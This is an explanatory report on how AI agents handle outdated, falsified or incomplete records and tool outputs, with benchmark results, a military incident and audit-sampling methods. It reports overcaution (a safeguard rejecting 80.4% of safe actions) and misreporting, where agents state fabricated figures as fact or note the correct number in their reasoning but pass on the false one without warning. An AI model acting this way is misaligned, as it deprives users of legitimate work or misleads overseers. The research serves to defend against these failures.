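Provenance tools only work if someone keeps them connected as data passes between teams. Between April and June 2026, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations, more than half of them working on cars and other safety-critical systems. Several said that one team is responsible for a data source, another for a model and a third for a check, but nobody is responsible for the chain that connects them, so a defect can pass through several stages that each look correct.

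The problem is partly technical. In older self-driving software, separate modules handled perception, planning and control, so engineers could find the module that failed. In newer systems, a single network turns camera images into steering, and one participant called the result "just a bunch of tensors", meaning arrays of numbers. To find the cause of a mistake, engineers have to experiment, for example by changing the training data and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

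An automated check can also seem independent of the data it checks when the two share an origin. An engineer described training a model on labelled sensor data, then finding bad labels by looking for sequences on which the model performed unusually badly. This finds mistakes at a scale no human team could manage. But the model learned from labels of the same kind, so it can miss mistakes that recur consistently in those labels. In a provenance graph, the model and the data it checks would have a common ancestor.

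Agents also accumulate their own memory, which a data architect called "a new silo" that the organisation's processes had not allowed for. One coding agent behaved strangely because its memory was corrupted, until staff cleared it and reloaded the code. The original data were sound, so checking the sources would not have found the fault.

Gopinath and colleagues recommend recording the origin, freshness and level of verification of every such item, and making someone accountable for the whole chain. Their interviews are better evidence for the problem than for these recommendations, which nobody has yet tested. The sample was small, recruitment relied partly on professional contacts, and only three participants discussed agent memory in depth.

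### A chatbot's inference about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The account comes from four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, two of the sources said armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said military aircraft were already in the air.

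Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) recounts CNN's reporting on the incident. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated the report. Shortly before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off. One source described the report as "entirely false". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

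Accounts disagree about who was to blame. The summary line of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst, but the article itself attributes it to the chatbot. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, both were at fault, because the chatbot made up the conclusion and the analyst failed to notice and sent it up the chain of command. The Jerusalem Post reports that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered the AI's role, which conflicts with the other accounts and may be a misreading of CNN's story.

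The division in The Maritime Executive fits the reported facts best, though "made up" may be too specific. The chatbot could have invented the finding, misread a product name in the manifest, or matched the ship to an intercepted message about another one. Nobody has published the chatbot's answer. A stored history of the query, with the entries the chatbot retrieved, would let investigators tell these explanations apart.

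A visible label might have prevented the scare. Schuler (2026) points out in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the format apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. If the report had opened with "Cargo identified by a chatbot from the manifest and other reporting; nobody has inspected it or checked the identification," officials would have known from the start what they learned only when aircraft were in the air. They called the operation off once they understood the report's origin and found the error, so an earlier warning would probably have led to an earlier check.

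The label would not have shown what was in the hold, and commanders in a hurry might have ignored it, as they reportedly ignored the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. It would also lose its value if it read only "AI-assisted", because the Pentagon wants AI in most of its work, and a warning on nearly every report does not help anyone decide which ones to check.

A label on each claim would be more useful. "The manifest lists this item" is a reading of a document, and "this item is a nuclear component" is an inference from it. Basu's system draws this distinction, and caught 82.3% of the planted cases in which a reply presented an inference as a fact. Intelligence Community Directive 203 has for years required human analysts at US intelligence agencies to make a similar distinction, between underlying information and their own judgments. CNN reported, however, that the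 military and the intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. Any label would also have had to be kept when AI was used a second time, to rewrite the findings in the standard format.

### Missing labels, dishonest signers and unread histories

Labels often disappear. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. Software can also drop an entry's history accidentally, for instance by copying "7.6" into a new table without the thermometer's serial number. C2PA lets a reader look up an image's lost manifest using an invisible watermark or a fingerprint of the image, but a bare number is too short to hold a watermark or produce a distinctive fingerprint.

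On the open web, a missing credential is weak evidence of anything. A clinic network that equips all its loggers to sign their readings can be stricter and have the agent query every unsigned reading. It should not let the agent discard them, because that would mostly remove readings from the clinics with the oldest equipment.

Signers can also lie or make mistakes, and signing devices can be tricked. In September 2025 a photographer used a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode to make it sign a picture it had not taken. Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. The signatures did not prevent the false picture, but they did identify which certificates to revoke. Signatures would likewise not stop a staff member from signing invented temperatures, but they help trace the damage. Once a nurse finds frozen vials where an entry recorded an in-range temperature, the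 agent can list every other entry signed with that key and every order that relied on one.

Few people will read a long history before approving an order for sixty doses, but software can check it for them. The vaccine agent's ordering tool could refuse an order unless the stock figure traces back to a physical count less than a week old, and could treat two matching figures as one whenever they share an origin. The manager would then have only a short list of exceptions to review. Because these rules act directly on the tool, they work even if the language model is not affected by a label in its context. Experimenters have begun to test whether such labels affect models.

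## How language-model agents respond to bad records in experiments

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 language models working tools and then altered what the tools returned. The models used a web search to answer 418 factual questions. A sub-agent, which is a second language model, summarised papers and novels that the main model did not see. A code executor ran the programs that the models wrote for 300 arithmetic problems.

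In the main test, the false content was plausible. When a model searched for the German chancellor, the results named Olaf Scholz, who no longer holds the office. The sub-agent's summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most language models, described the design as using convolution instead of attention. The code executor's numbers were off by a factor of up to two, and half of them also had the wrong sign.

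Yang and colleagues used two measures:

- The **adoption rate** is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer contained the false content, out of the runs in which that content reached the agent.
- The **override rate** is the adoption rate on items that the same model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

An agent that knows nothing about a question has little choice but to accept a search result, so the override rate is better evidence of misplaced trust.

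| Tool | Correct answers without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The models varied widely around these averages. When the code executor returned false results, Muse Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of them and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%. No model resisted false results from all three tools.

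The models chose search results over their own memory almost as often for facts that never change (53.9%) as for fast-changing ones (56.1%), so it is hard to defend this behavior on the grounds that facts change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading altered search results.

Implausible errors misled the models less often. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the rate at which models adopted it fell to 12.6%. Models adopted 56.3% of the executor's false numbers when the numbers had the right sign and 14.7% when they had the wrong one.

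A smaller search test covered four larger models, with one run on each of 90 questions.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The override rates are imprecise because they rest on few questions. For Sonnet 5, the 95% interval runs from 14% to 55%. The test was also hard to pass by searching more, because the researchers removed the right answer from the search results and put the same false value in every time.

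### Stating the right answer and passing on the false one

Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning that six models wrote out before giving the false number as their final answer. With the code executor, two Qwen models had noted a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of these runs, and had mentioned the correct number in 73.0% and 64.2%. One of the two never added a warning to its answer, and the other did so in 6.9% of cases.

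The count of conflicts may be somewhat inflated because it includes remarks about rounding and formatting. The count of correct numbers is harder to dismiss. Mentions of conflicts were far less common for the two GPT models in the comparison, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may have omitted such mentions.

The experiment does not establish why a model that has the right number reports the wrong one. One clue is that six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when the executor returned them but only 1.8% when the user stated the same numbers. But the prompts with a tool also told the model to use it, so some models may have been following that instruction instead of misjudging the number. With search, models adopted false results about as often when they came from a user as when they came from the tool.

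### When a misleading tool is worse than none

A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using. To find out when, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (*Don't Blindly Trust It*, 2026) ran the same agents with correct tool results, with misleading results and without results. Without results, the agents could still call the tool but got no evidence back, so they had to rely on what the model had learned in training.

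| Task and model | Correct results | No results | Misleading results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The scores for multi-step questions measure word overlap with the right answer, on a scale up to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

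These figures show how reliable a tool has to be. Write C, N and M for the scores with correct, no and misleading results, and suppose the tool misleads the agent on a share q of the questions. Using the tool is better than having no results as long as (1 − q)C + qM > N, which means

q < (C − N)/(C − M).

On the multi-step questions, the limit is 56% for Qwen2.5-7B and 21% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o does better than Qwen2.5-7B without the tool, so it gains less from correct results and can tolerate fewer misleading ones.

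Many runs probably ended without an answer, so the low scores do not mean that the agents repeated false facts nearly every time. When the results were misleading, GPT-4o used an average of 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps, so it probably often ran out of steps before finding an answer. The 11% score on the fact-checking task is lower than random guessing would get, which also suggests that many runs gave no usable verdict. An agent that fails to answer is less dangerous than one that orders vaccine based on a false count, but both are scored as failures.

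The damage also depended on how long the misleading results continued. When only the first search was misleading and later ones were correct, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, not far below its 44.8 with correct results throughout. The model's runs were more likely to fail when its first step was longer and more hedged, so an overseer can't assume that an agent expressing uncertainty is discounting bad evidence.

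### Wrong answers after a check

Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, built a benchmark called ToxicBench to test whether it helps for an agent to recheck results it doubts. The main test uses 118 data-analysis tasks on small tables, mostly with fewer than a dozen rows. Software alters the result of a query but leaves the table intact, so the agent can still find the right answer. In one task, the agent asks which store had the highest revenue and gets the right amount with the wrong store's name.

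A GPT model running in three agent frameworks solved 92% to 99% of the tasks when the results were true and 59% to 67% when they were altered, a drop of 26 to 39 percentage points depending on the framework. In 14% to 26% of the runs, the false result never reached the agent, so the effect on agents that received one was probably larger.

In those runs, only the first relevant result was false. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which every relevant result had a fixed chance, from 25% to 100%, of being false. In 101 of those trials, the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer.

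In 78 of the 101 cases, every check also returned altered data. In the other 23, at least one check was unaltered, but the automatic analysis could find the right answer in the data in only one case. This suggests that the agents were not ignoring the results of their checks.

A separate test on three public tables isolated the effect of the evidence. The agent was right in 95 of 96 runs when its second attempt received true data, and in none when the data were false again. If an entry in the stock database is wrong, the vaccine agent gains nothing by querying it again, because the entry will still be wrong, but a nurse's recount could correct it.

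### Results with missing rows

Tools can also mislead an agent by returning only part of the data. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) introduced nine kinds of fault into file, database and web tools and ran four agents on 30 tasks, for a total of 2,100 runs. Agents did worst when a tool returned a truncated or otherwise degraded result that looked normal, stating a wrong answer as fact in 38.3% of those runs. When the system denied access outright, they did so in 15.3% of runs, and in 78.1% they either reported that they could not get the data or gave no result.

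One agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750, because the tool had returned only half of the rows. Each returned row was correct, so this was an unrepresentative record in the sense used earlier. In 91% of the runs with incomplete or garbled data, the agents repeated the faulty call at most once.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combined a stronger language model with checks in ordinary code. Wrong answers stated as fact fell from 17.3% to 10.8% of all faulty runs, and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. The code checks whether a figure appears in the tool results and whether a total matches the rows the agent retrieved. The $32,000 total would pass, because it is the correct sum of those rows. The tool receipts described in the previous section have the same limit.

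### Outdated memories

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice that something in their memory is no longer true. In one scenario a user tells an assistant about cycling to work every day, and months later mentions having broken a leg. The second remark never mentions cycling, but the assistant should stop assuming that the user cycles. The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, hidden in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words), with three questions about each:

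- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a request that assumes the old fact, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle that the user rides every day;
- a practical request that mentions neither fact, such as a commuting plan for the week.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. Gemini's score depended heavily on the question.

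| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Practical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| New remark concerns the same fact | 92% | 30% | 71% |
| New remark affects the old fact indirectly | 69% | 14% | 55% |

Gemini often recognised that a fact was outdated when asked about it, but accepted the same fact when a request assumed it was true. So a manager who writes "Since Clinic 7 has forty doses, cancel its order" could get a worse response than one who first asks how many doses the clinic has.

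Chao and colleagues also built a memory system that checks each new remark as it arrives and identifies which older memories the remark makes obsolete. With this system, the score of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rose from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of its advantage over Gemini came from requests that assumed the old fact, on which it scored 78% and 75%. It scored only 32% and 43% on practical requests, below Gemini.

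Every scenario contains an outdated memory, so the scores do not measure how often a system discards a memory that is still true. Some of the intended answers are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. The intended answer is that the user has moved, but the user might be on holiday.

Results also vary with the software that stores and retrieves the memories. In *StaleBench* (2026), a later benchmark, a model using the memory system LangMem answered 83% of questions correctly from the five memories it retrieved. Its score rose to 92% after further processing that included merging memories about the same person or thing.

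### Rejecting too little or too much

An agent could bring its adoption rate to zero by rejecting everything its tools return. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts wrong rejections as well as wrong acceptances. Its benchmark, TRUST-BENCH, has 1,970 episodes. In each, an agent tries an unfamiliar tool three times, and a safeguard then decides whether to allow a final action. In the harmful episodes, the tool behaves almost normally during the trials, and only the final action does damage. Each harmful episode has a closely matched safe one.

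| Safeguard | Harmful actions accepted | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Two existing safeguards, ToolShield and GuardAgent | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 asked to judge the action | 22.2% | 80.4% |
| Mistral-7B trained on the benchmark | 4.2% | 5.0% |

GPT-5.4 blocked most of the harmful actions but would also have stopped nearly all useful work. Yan and colleagues combine the two errors in a score of 100 − 2a − 1.5r, where a is the percentage of harmful actions accepted and r is the percentage of safe ones rejected. Negative results count as zero. The trained model scores 84.2, and every other safeguard in the table scores zero. The weights depend on how bad each mistake is assumed to be, so an overseer who judges the mistakes differently should look at the two error rates instead.

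If one action in a hundred were harmful, even the trained model would reject about five safe actions for each harmful one it stopped. On tools from other benchmarks, the method rejected 25.5% of safe actions, which at the same rate of harm makes about 25 false alarms for each real one. The method also relies on structured clues, such as warnings and mismatch scores, that the benchmark supplies after each trial. A real ordering system may not report that its own answers are inconsistent.

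### Remedies, and their cost when the record is correct

The simplest remedy is to add an instruction to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested three instructions on six models. They told the model to compare tool results with its own knowledge, to verify conflicting results through further tool calls, or to disclose conflicts to the user. The table shows the models' accuracy when the tool's results were correct and how often they adopted false results.

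| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search, adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent, accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent, adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code executor, accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code executor, adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

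Telling models to compare results with their memory reduced adoption of false results the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made models reject true information. For search, adoption fell by 7.8 points, and accuracy when the results were correct fell by 3.3 points. Even if every avoided adoption became a correct answer, the instruction would raise overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results were false.

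The instruction to verify barely reduced accuracy, though extra tool calls take time and money. Its benefit varied by model. With the instruction, GPT-5.4-nano adopted false numbers from the code executor 29 points less often, but it adopted false search results no less often. A likely reason is that the executor altered every number it printed, so an agent could detect the fault by asking for a sum it already knew, while the altered search allowed no similar test.

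Mandatory checks can work better than optional ones. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 mathematics problems, altering at most one tool result in each. Accuracy fell from 100% to 72.4% for Haiku and 81.5% for Sonnet. Both returned to 100% when the software made them review their work before submitting an answer. With an optional verifier, they scored between 79% and 85%, largely because they often did not use it.

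The mandatory review led each model to question one correct result in 31, but this didn't change any final answer. But the problems were easy enough to solve without the tool, and calling the tool again returned the true result. The review would help less if a model could not work out the answer itself and its tool kept failing.

Retries have a similar limitation. On the same 118 ToxicBench tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 89% in one attempt with altered results. Retrying from scratch raised this to 100%. Instructing the model to verify its first answer raised it only to 90%, or to 97% with a checklist of common errors. The plain retry worked so well because only the first result was false. The ranking is also uncertain, because human graders reviewing 20 of the tasks gave the verification run the same perfect score as the retry.

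One attempt took 17 seconds on average, and two took between 34 and 40. A retry is worth the extra time when the problem is a temporary software fault, but when the database lists an expired dose as usable, a retry doubles the time and returns the same entry.

Reliability labels had a modest effect when Yang and colleagues attached them to the false search results and told the models to consider them. A "Low" label reduced the share of false results that models adopted from 75.4% to 70.3%, while with a "High" label the share was 74.9%. Labels naming the source barely changed adoption. Models adopted 72.2% of false results labeled as coming from Reuters and 72.0% of those labeled as coming from Reddit.

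A provenance label in an agent's context is thus a weak safeguard by itself, at least for these six models. The test put labels only on false results, so it did not measure how many true results a model would reject because of a "Low" label. Some old entries in a real database are correct, so even a label that worked perfectly on false entries could cause unnecessary recounts.

*Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) reports a larger benefit from a different kind of score, an estimate of whether the agent had called the tool correctly. When each tool result came with this score, task success rose by 12 and 14 percentage points on two benchmarks. The score helps with badly written queries, but a correct query to an outdated database would still get a good score.

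**Extra training** gave the least consistent results. Yang and colleagues trained three models on search tasks with several standard methods. Training GPT-OSS-20B on examples of resisting false results raised the rate at which it adopted them from 68.8% to 78.6%, and lowered its accuracy with correct results from 94.5% to 85.6%. A method that rewards the preferred of two responses reduced adoption of false results in all three models, but by at most 4.7 percentage points, and the model that improved most lost 1.7 points of accuracy. Larger training runs might do better.

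Rejecting a bad result helps only if the agent has something better to use. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that ran each query more than once and accepted the result only if the runs agreed. At high levels of corruption, it rejected nearly all the misleading results for Qwen2.5-7B, but its final answers improved only a little because the model then had to answer from memory. With Llama-3.1-8B, the filter made the final answers worse.

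### How far do these results reach?

The researchers planted faults in nearly every run of the altered conditions, so an adoption rate of 68% measures how often agents repeated a falsehood when given one, not how often their answers are false in general. If 1% of search results were false in the same way, about 0.7% of answers would repeat a falsehood. Calculating the real figure requires audits, like those of the vaccine refrigerators, to find out how often the records are wrong.

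Trusting a tool over memory is also usually the right policy. The six models that received the extra instructions answered 94.2% of the questions correctly with true search results, but only about 53% without the tool. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), some agents relied on a tool too little. The agents ran a geochemistry simulator, and some GPT models computed the right value but answered from a second file instead of the simulator's report. Telling these models that the report was authoritative stopped them from skipping it and restored GPT-5.2's earlier accuracy. The same instruction would be harmful if the report were wrong, so its value depends on how well the person writing it judges the report's reliability.

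Many of the models tested were small or old. Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on models from 2024, and most of the 14 models in the main overreliance test were small or inexpensive versions. But greater general ability does not guarantee better handling of faults. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (in 62.9% of faulty runs, compared with 67.6%) but stated a wrong answer as fact more than three times as often.

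Newer models than those tested above are now available, so these scores may not reflect the limit of current systems. *MemoryTax* (2026) reports results for two of them on a different test of memory for long conversations. With the whole conversation in context, GPT-6 Luna scored 92% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95%, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini scored only 8.7% on STALE, so a good score on the conversation test does not predict a good score on STALE. The newer models would have to be run on STALE to find out whether they also notice when a memory is out of date.

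Better models should make the most progress on errors they already have the means to correct, such as a wrong sum they can recompute or a false statement about Laika's flight. They are likely to gain less on a wrong stock count for Clinic 7 that nothing else in the agent's records contradicts.

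## Checking records against the world: when, how many and by what means

When a stock count is wrong and nothing else in the records contradicts it, somebody has to look in the refrigerator to find the error. That takes a nurse away from patients, so the agent cannot ask for a recount before every order. It needs a way to decide which entries justify one.

### When a check pays

Let p be the chance that an entry is wrong, L the loss if the agent acts on a wrong entry, and c the cost of a check. Suppose for now that a check always reveals the truth in time. Acting without checking then costs pL on average, while checking costs c whatever the answer, so the check pays if

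pL > c.

The three-day-old stock count from earlier had a 26% chance of being out of date. If a wrong count leads to a loss of $2,000, the expected loss is $520, so a $15 phone call to a nurse is worth making. The call is worth making whenever the chance is above 0.75%, since 0.0075 × $2,000 is $15. With one change every ten days on average, the chance passes 0.75% in under two hours.

The rule does not require a call every two hours, which no clinic would tolerate. L is the average loss over all the ways an entry can be wrong, and a count that is off by one vial usually harms nobody. If only one change in twenty is big enough to cause the $2,000 loss, L is $100, and the call is worth making only once the count is about 39 hours old.

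Checks also miss some errors. If a check catches a share d of the errors, the condition becomes dpL > c. A nurse who glances at the shelf might catch 80% of wrong counts, so the call would be worth up to $416 in the original example.

The agent may also have a safe alternative to trusting the entry. Suppose the count says the clinic has enough vaccine, so trusting it means placing no order. The agent could order anyway, and if the count was right, $300 worth of surplus doses would expire. Write ℓ for the loss from trusting a false entry and g for the loss from ignoring a true one. Without a check, trusting the count costs pℓ = $520 on average and ordering anyway costs (1 − p)g = $222, so the agent should order. A check saves the smaller of the two amounts, because that is the loss the agent would otherwise accept:

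value of a check = min{pℓ, (1 − p)g}.

The call is therefore worth $222, not $520. If the surplus would waste only $15, the call would be worth $11 and the agent should order without phoning.

### Actions that cannot be undone

Suppose the agent is about to pay $2,000 for a shipment that will be useless if a certain entry is wrong. The supplier accepts cancellations within a week for $30, and the agent would discover the mistake in time nine times out of ten. The average loss from a wrong entry is then 0.9 × $30 + 0.1 × $2,000, or $227. If the entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $2.27, so a $15 call to check it is not worth making. If the supplier accepts no cancellations, the expected loss is $20 and the call is worth making. The chance of error needed to justify the call falls from 6.6% to 0.75%.

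An agent can sometimes make an action reversible. For example, the CDC advises setting suspect doses apart instead of throwing them away, which takes some shelf space.

For the most serious actions, the cost of a check hardly matters. In the earlier invented example, a ten-year-old label on a building had an 18% chance of being out of date. If comparing the label with recent images takes an analyst an hour and costs $100, the check is worth doing whenever a mistaken strike would do more than about $560 of harm. Only the danger of delay could justify skipping it, for instance if the target were about to fire.

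Expected loss is also the same for a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 million as for a certain loss of $2,000. An organisation that a $2 million loss would bankrupt should check more often than the formula implies.

### ERRAND: checks that compete with the agent's own work

Some agents have to make the checks themselves, which leaves fewer steps for their tasks. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) presents a scheduler for such agents and tests it in a simulated world where a language model made deliveries and ran errands for 2,000 steps. The model started with a briefing of 26 items, all true at the time, such as which paths were open. The world then changed without notice and sometimes changed back.

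The scheduler works in four stages:

1. **Belief.** For each item it keeps a probability q that the item is no longer true. After a check confirms the item, q starts near zero and drifts towards λ/(λ + μ), where λ is the rate at which the fact changes and μ the rate at which it changes back. One group of facts had rates of 0.006 and 0.020, so q levelled off at 23%. If an ordinary task takes the agent past the place in question, the scheduler updates q for free.
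2. **Value.** It calculates min{qℓ, (1 − q)g}, the formula derived above. The value is zero when the agent is certain either way, and it peaks at q = g/(g + ℓ), which is 13% with the vaccine agent's $300 and $2,000. The scheduler then multiplies the value by how often the agent uses the item and how long the answer should stay useful.
3. **Price.** Checking something at distance d takes d + 1 actions. The scheduler divides the value by that number and compares the result with the going price of an action. This price rises when checks use up their budget and falls when budget is left over.
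4. **Not checking.** If no check is worth its price, the agent carries on with its tasks. For the vaccine agent, with a price of $15 per call, there are two such ranges. Below a 0.75% chance of error it should trust the count, and above 95% it should order without asking.

When a check shows that an item has changed, the scheduler stores the new value but keeps the old one in case the item changes back.

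Without checks, the agent succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on an item that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on an item that had changed. The next table shows success on all the steps that checking could affect, with a budget of 12 checking actions per hundred steps.

| Policy | Success | Steps spent on checks |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 0% |
| Withhold every false item, using perfect knowledge of which are false | 53.8% | 0% |
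| Check items at random | 60.8% | 10.6% |
| Check on a fixed schedule | 61.4% | 10.8% |
| Eager: check the most doubtful item whenever the budget allows | 61.9% | 12.1% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% | 10.9% |

Knowing exactly which items were false raised the agent's success rate by less than three percentage points, because it still lacked the true values. With no limit on checking, the eager policy used 70.7% of its steps for checks and succeeded on 67.4% of tasks, while ERRAND used 11.0% of its steps for checks and succeeded more often.

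ERRAND's ten-point lead over eager checking falls to 1.8 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.5) when only the steps where the agent used an item from the briefing are counted. This measure leaves out the cases in which the agent avoided using a false item, which are part of the benefit. ERRAND also failed a stricter test that Wu and colleagues had set in advance. It had to beat eager checking on both measures of success and on spending for at least two of three budgets, but did so for only one.

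The simulation made checking easier than it is in a clinic. A program changed the facts at set rates, most items contained a single fact, and an agent that reached the right place always learned the truth, whereas a nurse can miscount. The scheduler also depends on calibrated beliefs. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with uncalibrated ones, success fell by 13 points, more than the scheduler's lead over eager checking. The vaccine agent's beliefs could easily be uncalibrated too, since nobody may have measured how fast its records go out of date.

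However, ERRAND did not need exact rates. In a second simulated world, Wu and colleagues varied the speed of change tenfold without giving the scheduler this information, and its success stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. Success with a schedule based on published estimates of how long facts stay true fell from 68.3% to 46.7%.

The main tests used a small model, Qwen3-8B. With a version half that size, the lead over eager checking shrank to 2.1 points. Tests on two small models are not enough to predict whether the lead would grow or disappear with the much stronger models now in use.

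### How many entries to check

An overseer may want to know whether a whole database deserves trust, not just one entry. Suppose a share π of the entries are false and somebody checks n of them, picked at random. Each has a chance of 1 − π of being true, so the chance that all n are true is (1 − π)ⁿ. To have at least a 95% chance of meeting a false entry, n must satisfy

1 − (1 − π)ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − π).

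If 2% of the entries are false, the right-hand side is 148.3, so 149 checks are enough.

| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, an overseer needs to check about 3/π entries at random, where π is the fraction that are false. The size of the database hardly matters. If 2% of entries are false, the overseer needs 138 checks for a database of 1,000 entries and 149 for one of a million. The quality of the checks matters more. If a check has only a 50% chance of recognising a false entry, the overseer of the larger database needs 299 checks instead of 149.

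If all 149 sampled entries are true, the overseer has good evidence that fewer than 2% of all entries are false, but not that none are. The sample is too small to estimate the share of false entries well. If three of the 149 are false, the estimated share is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 5.8%.

Random samples are bad at finding a single disastrous entry. The US military had struck 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, and a random sample of 149 of them would have had a 2.7% chance of including the school in Minab. Auditors deal with this problem by combining methods. Under *AS 1105*, the audit-evidence standard of the PCAOB, which regulates auditors of US public companies, an auditor may examine every item above a certain amount, or every suspicious one. But the auditor cannot project the results to the remaining items, and needs a representative sample to learn about those.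 An overseer could likewise require a check of every entry that an irreversible action relies on, and sample the rest.

### Why the sample must be random and secret

The formula assumes that every entry is equally likely to be chosen, so inspectors cannot skip hard-to-reach clinics. Checking many entries at a few clinics to save on travel can also weaken a sample. Suppose two clinics out of a hundred invent all their entries, so that about 2% of the database is false. An inspector who checks fifteen entries at each of ten random clinics makes 150 checks, but has only a 19% chance of visiting either of the two.

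A forger who knows which entries an inspector will check can make those true and falsify the rest, and no number of such checks will catch the forgery. Keeping the selection secret makes forgery riskier. If every entry has an independent 10% chance of being checked and nobody at the clinic knows which ones will be, a person who forges one entry has a 10% chance of being caught, and a person who forges twenty has an 88% chance.

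The inspector can keep the selection secret by making it after the clinic has filed its records. For example, the clinic could submit November's log with an outside time stamp, and the inspector could choose the entries using one of NIST's public random values from the next day. The clinic could not have predicted the choice, and it could verify afterwards that the inspector had not singled it out.

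The visit also has to be kept secret until it happens. A nurse who expects an inspector on Thursday can tidy the refrigerator on Wednesday. The PCAOB warns auditors that an observation is evidence only about the moment it takes place, and that people may work differently when watched.

An inspector who visits on Thursday also cannot measure Saturday's temperature. To check past readings, the inspector needs a second instrument that was running at the time, like the loggers that the US health inspectors left beside the practices' own thermometers.

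### How auditors get evidence from outside

An auditor who wants to verify a company's cash usually has nothing to count, because a bank balance is an entry in a database. Auditing rules are therefore largely about which records to believe. Under AS 1105, evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company rather than from inside it, when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through others, and when it is an original rather than a copy. Collecting more evidence of the same kind does not make up for poor quality. By these standards, an agent that reads a clinic's own report in a head-office database has weak evidence.

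Companies often give auditors electronic documents that came from outsiders, such as bank statements, so the regulator added a rule about them. For financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, auditors must find out where such a document came from and how the company handled it (PCAOB, 2025). They must also test whether the company changed it, or test the controls that should prevent changes. An agent that receives a supplier's email through the clinic has the same problem, because the clinic could have changed the email.

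A stronger method is confirmation, in which the auditor writes to an outside party to check a record. PCAOB's *AS 2310*, which applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, requires auditors to choose the items, send the requests and receive the replies themselves. For cash that a third party holds, they must either confirm the amount this way or look directly at the third party's records. A reply from a different address than the one on the request is one warning sign. Auditors must not send requests or receive replies through a service whose controls the audited company could override.

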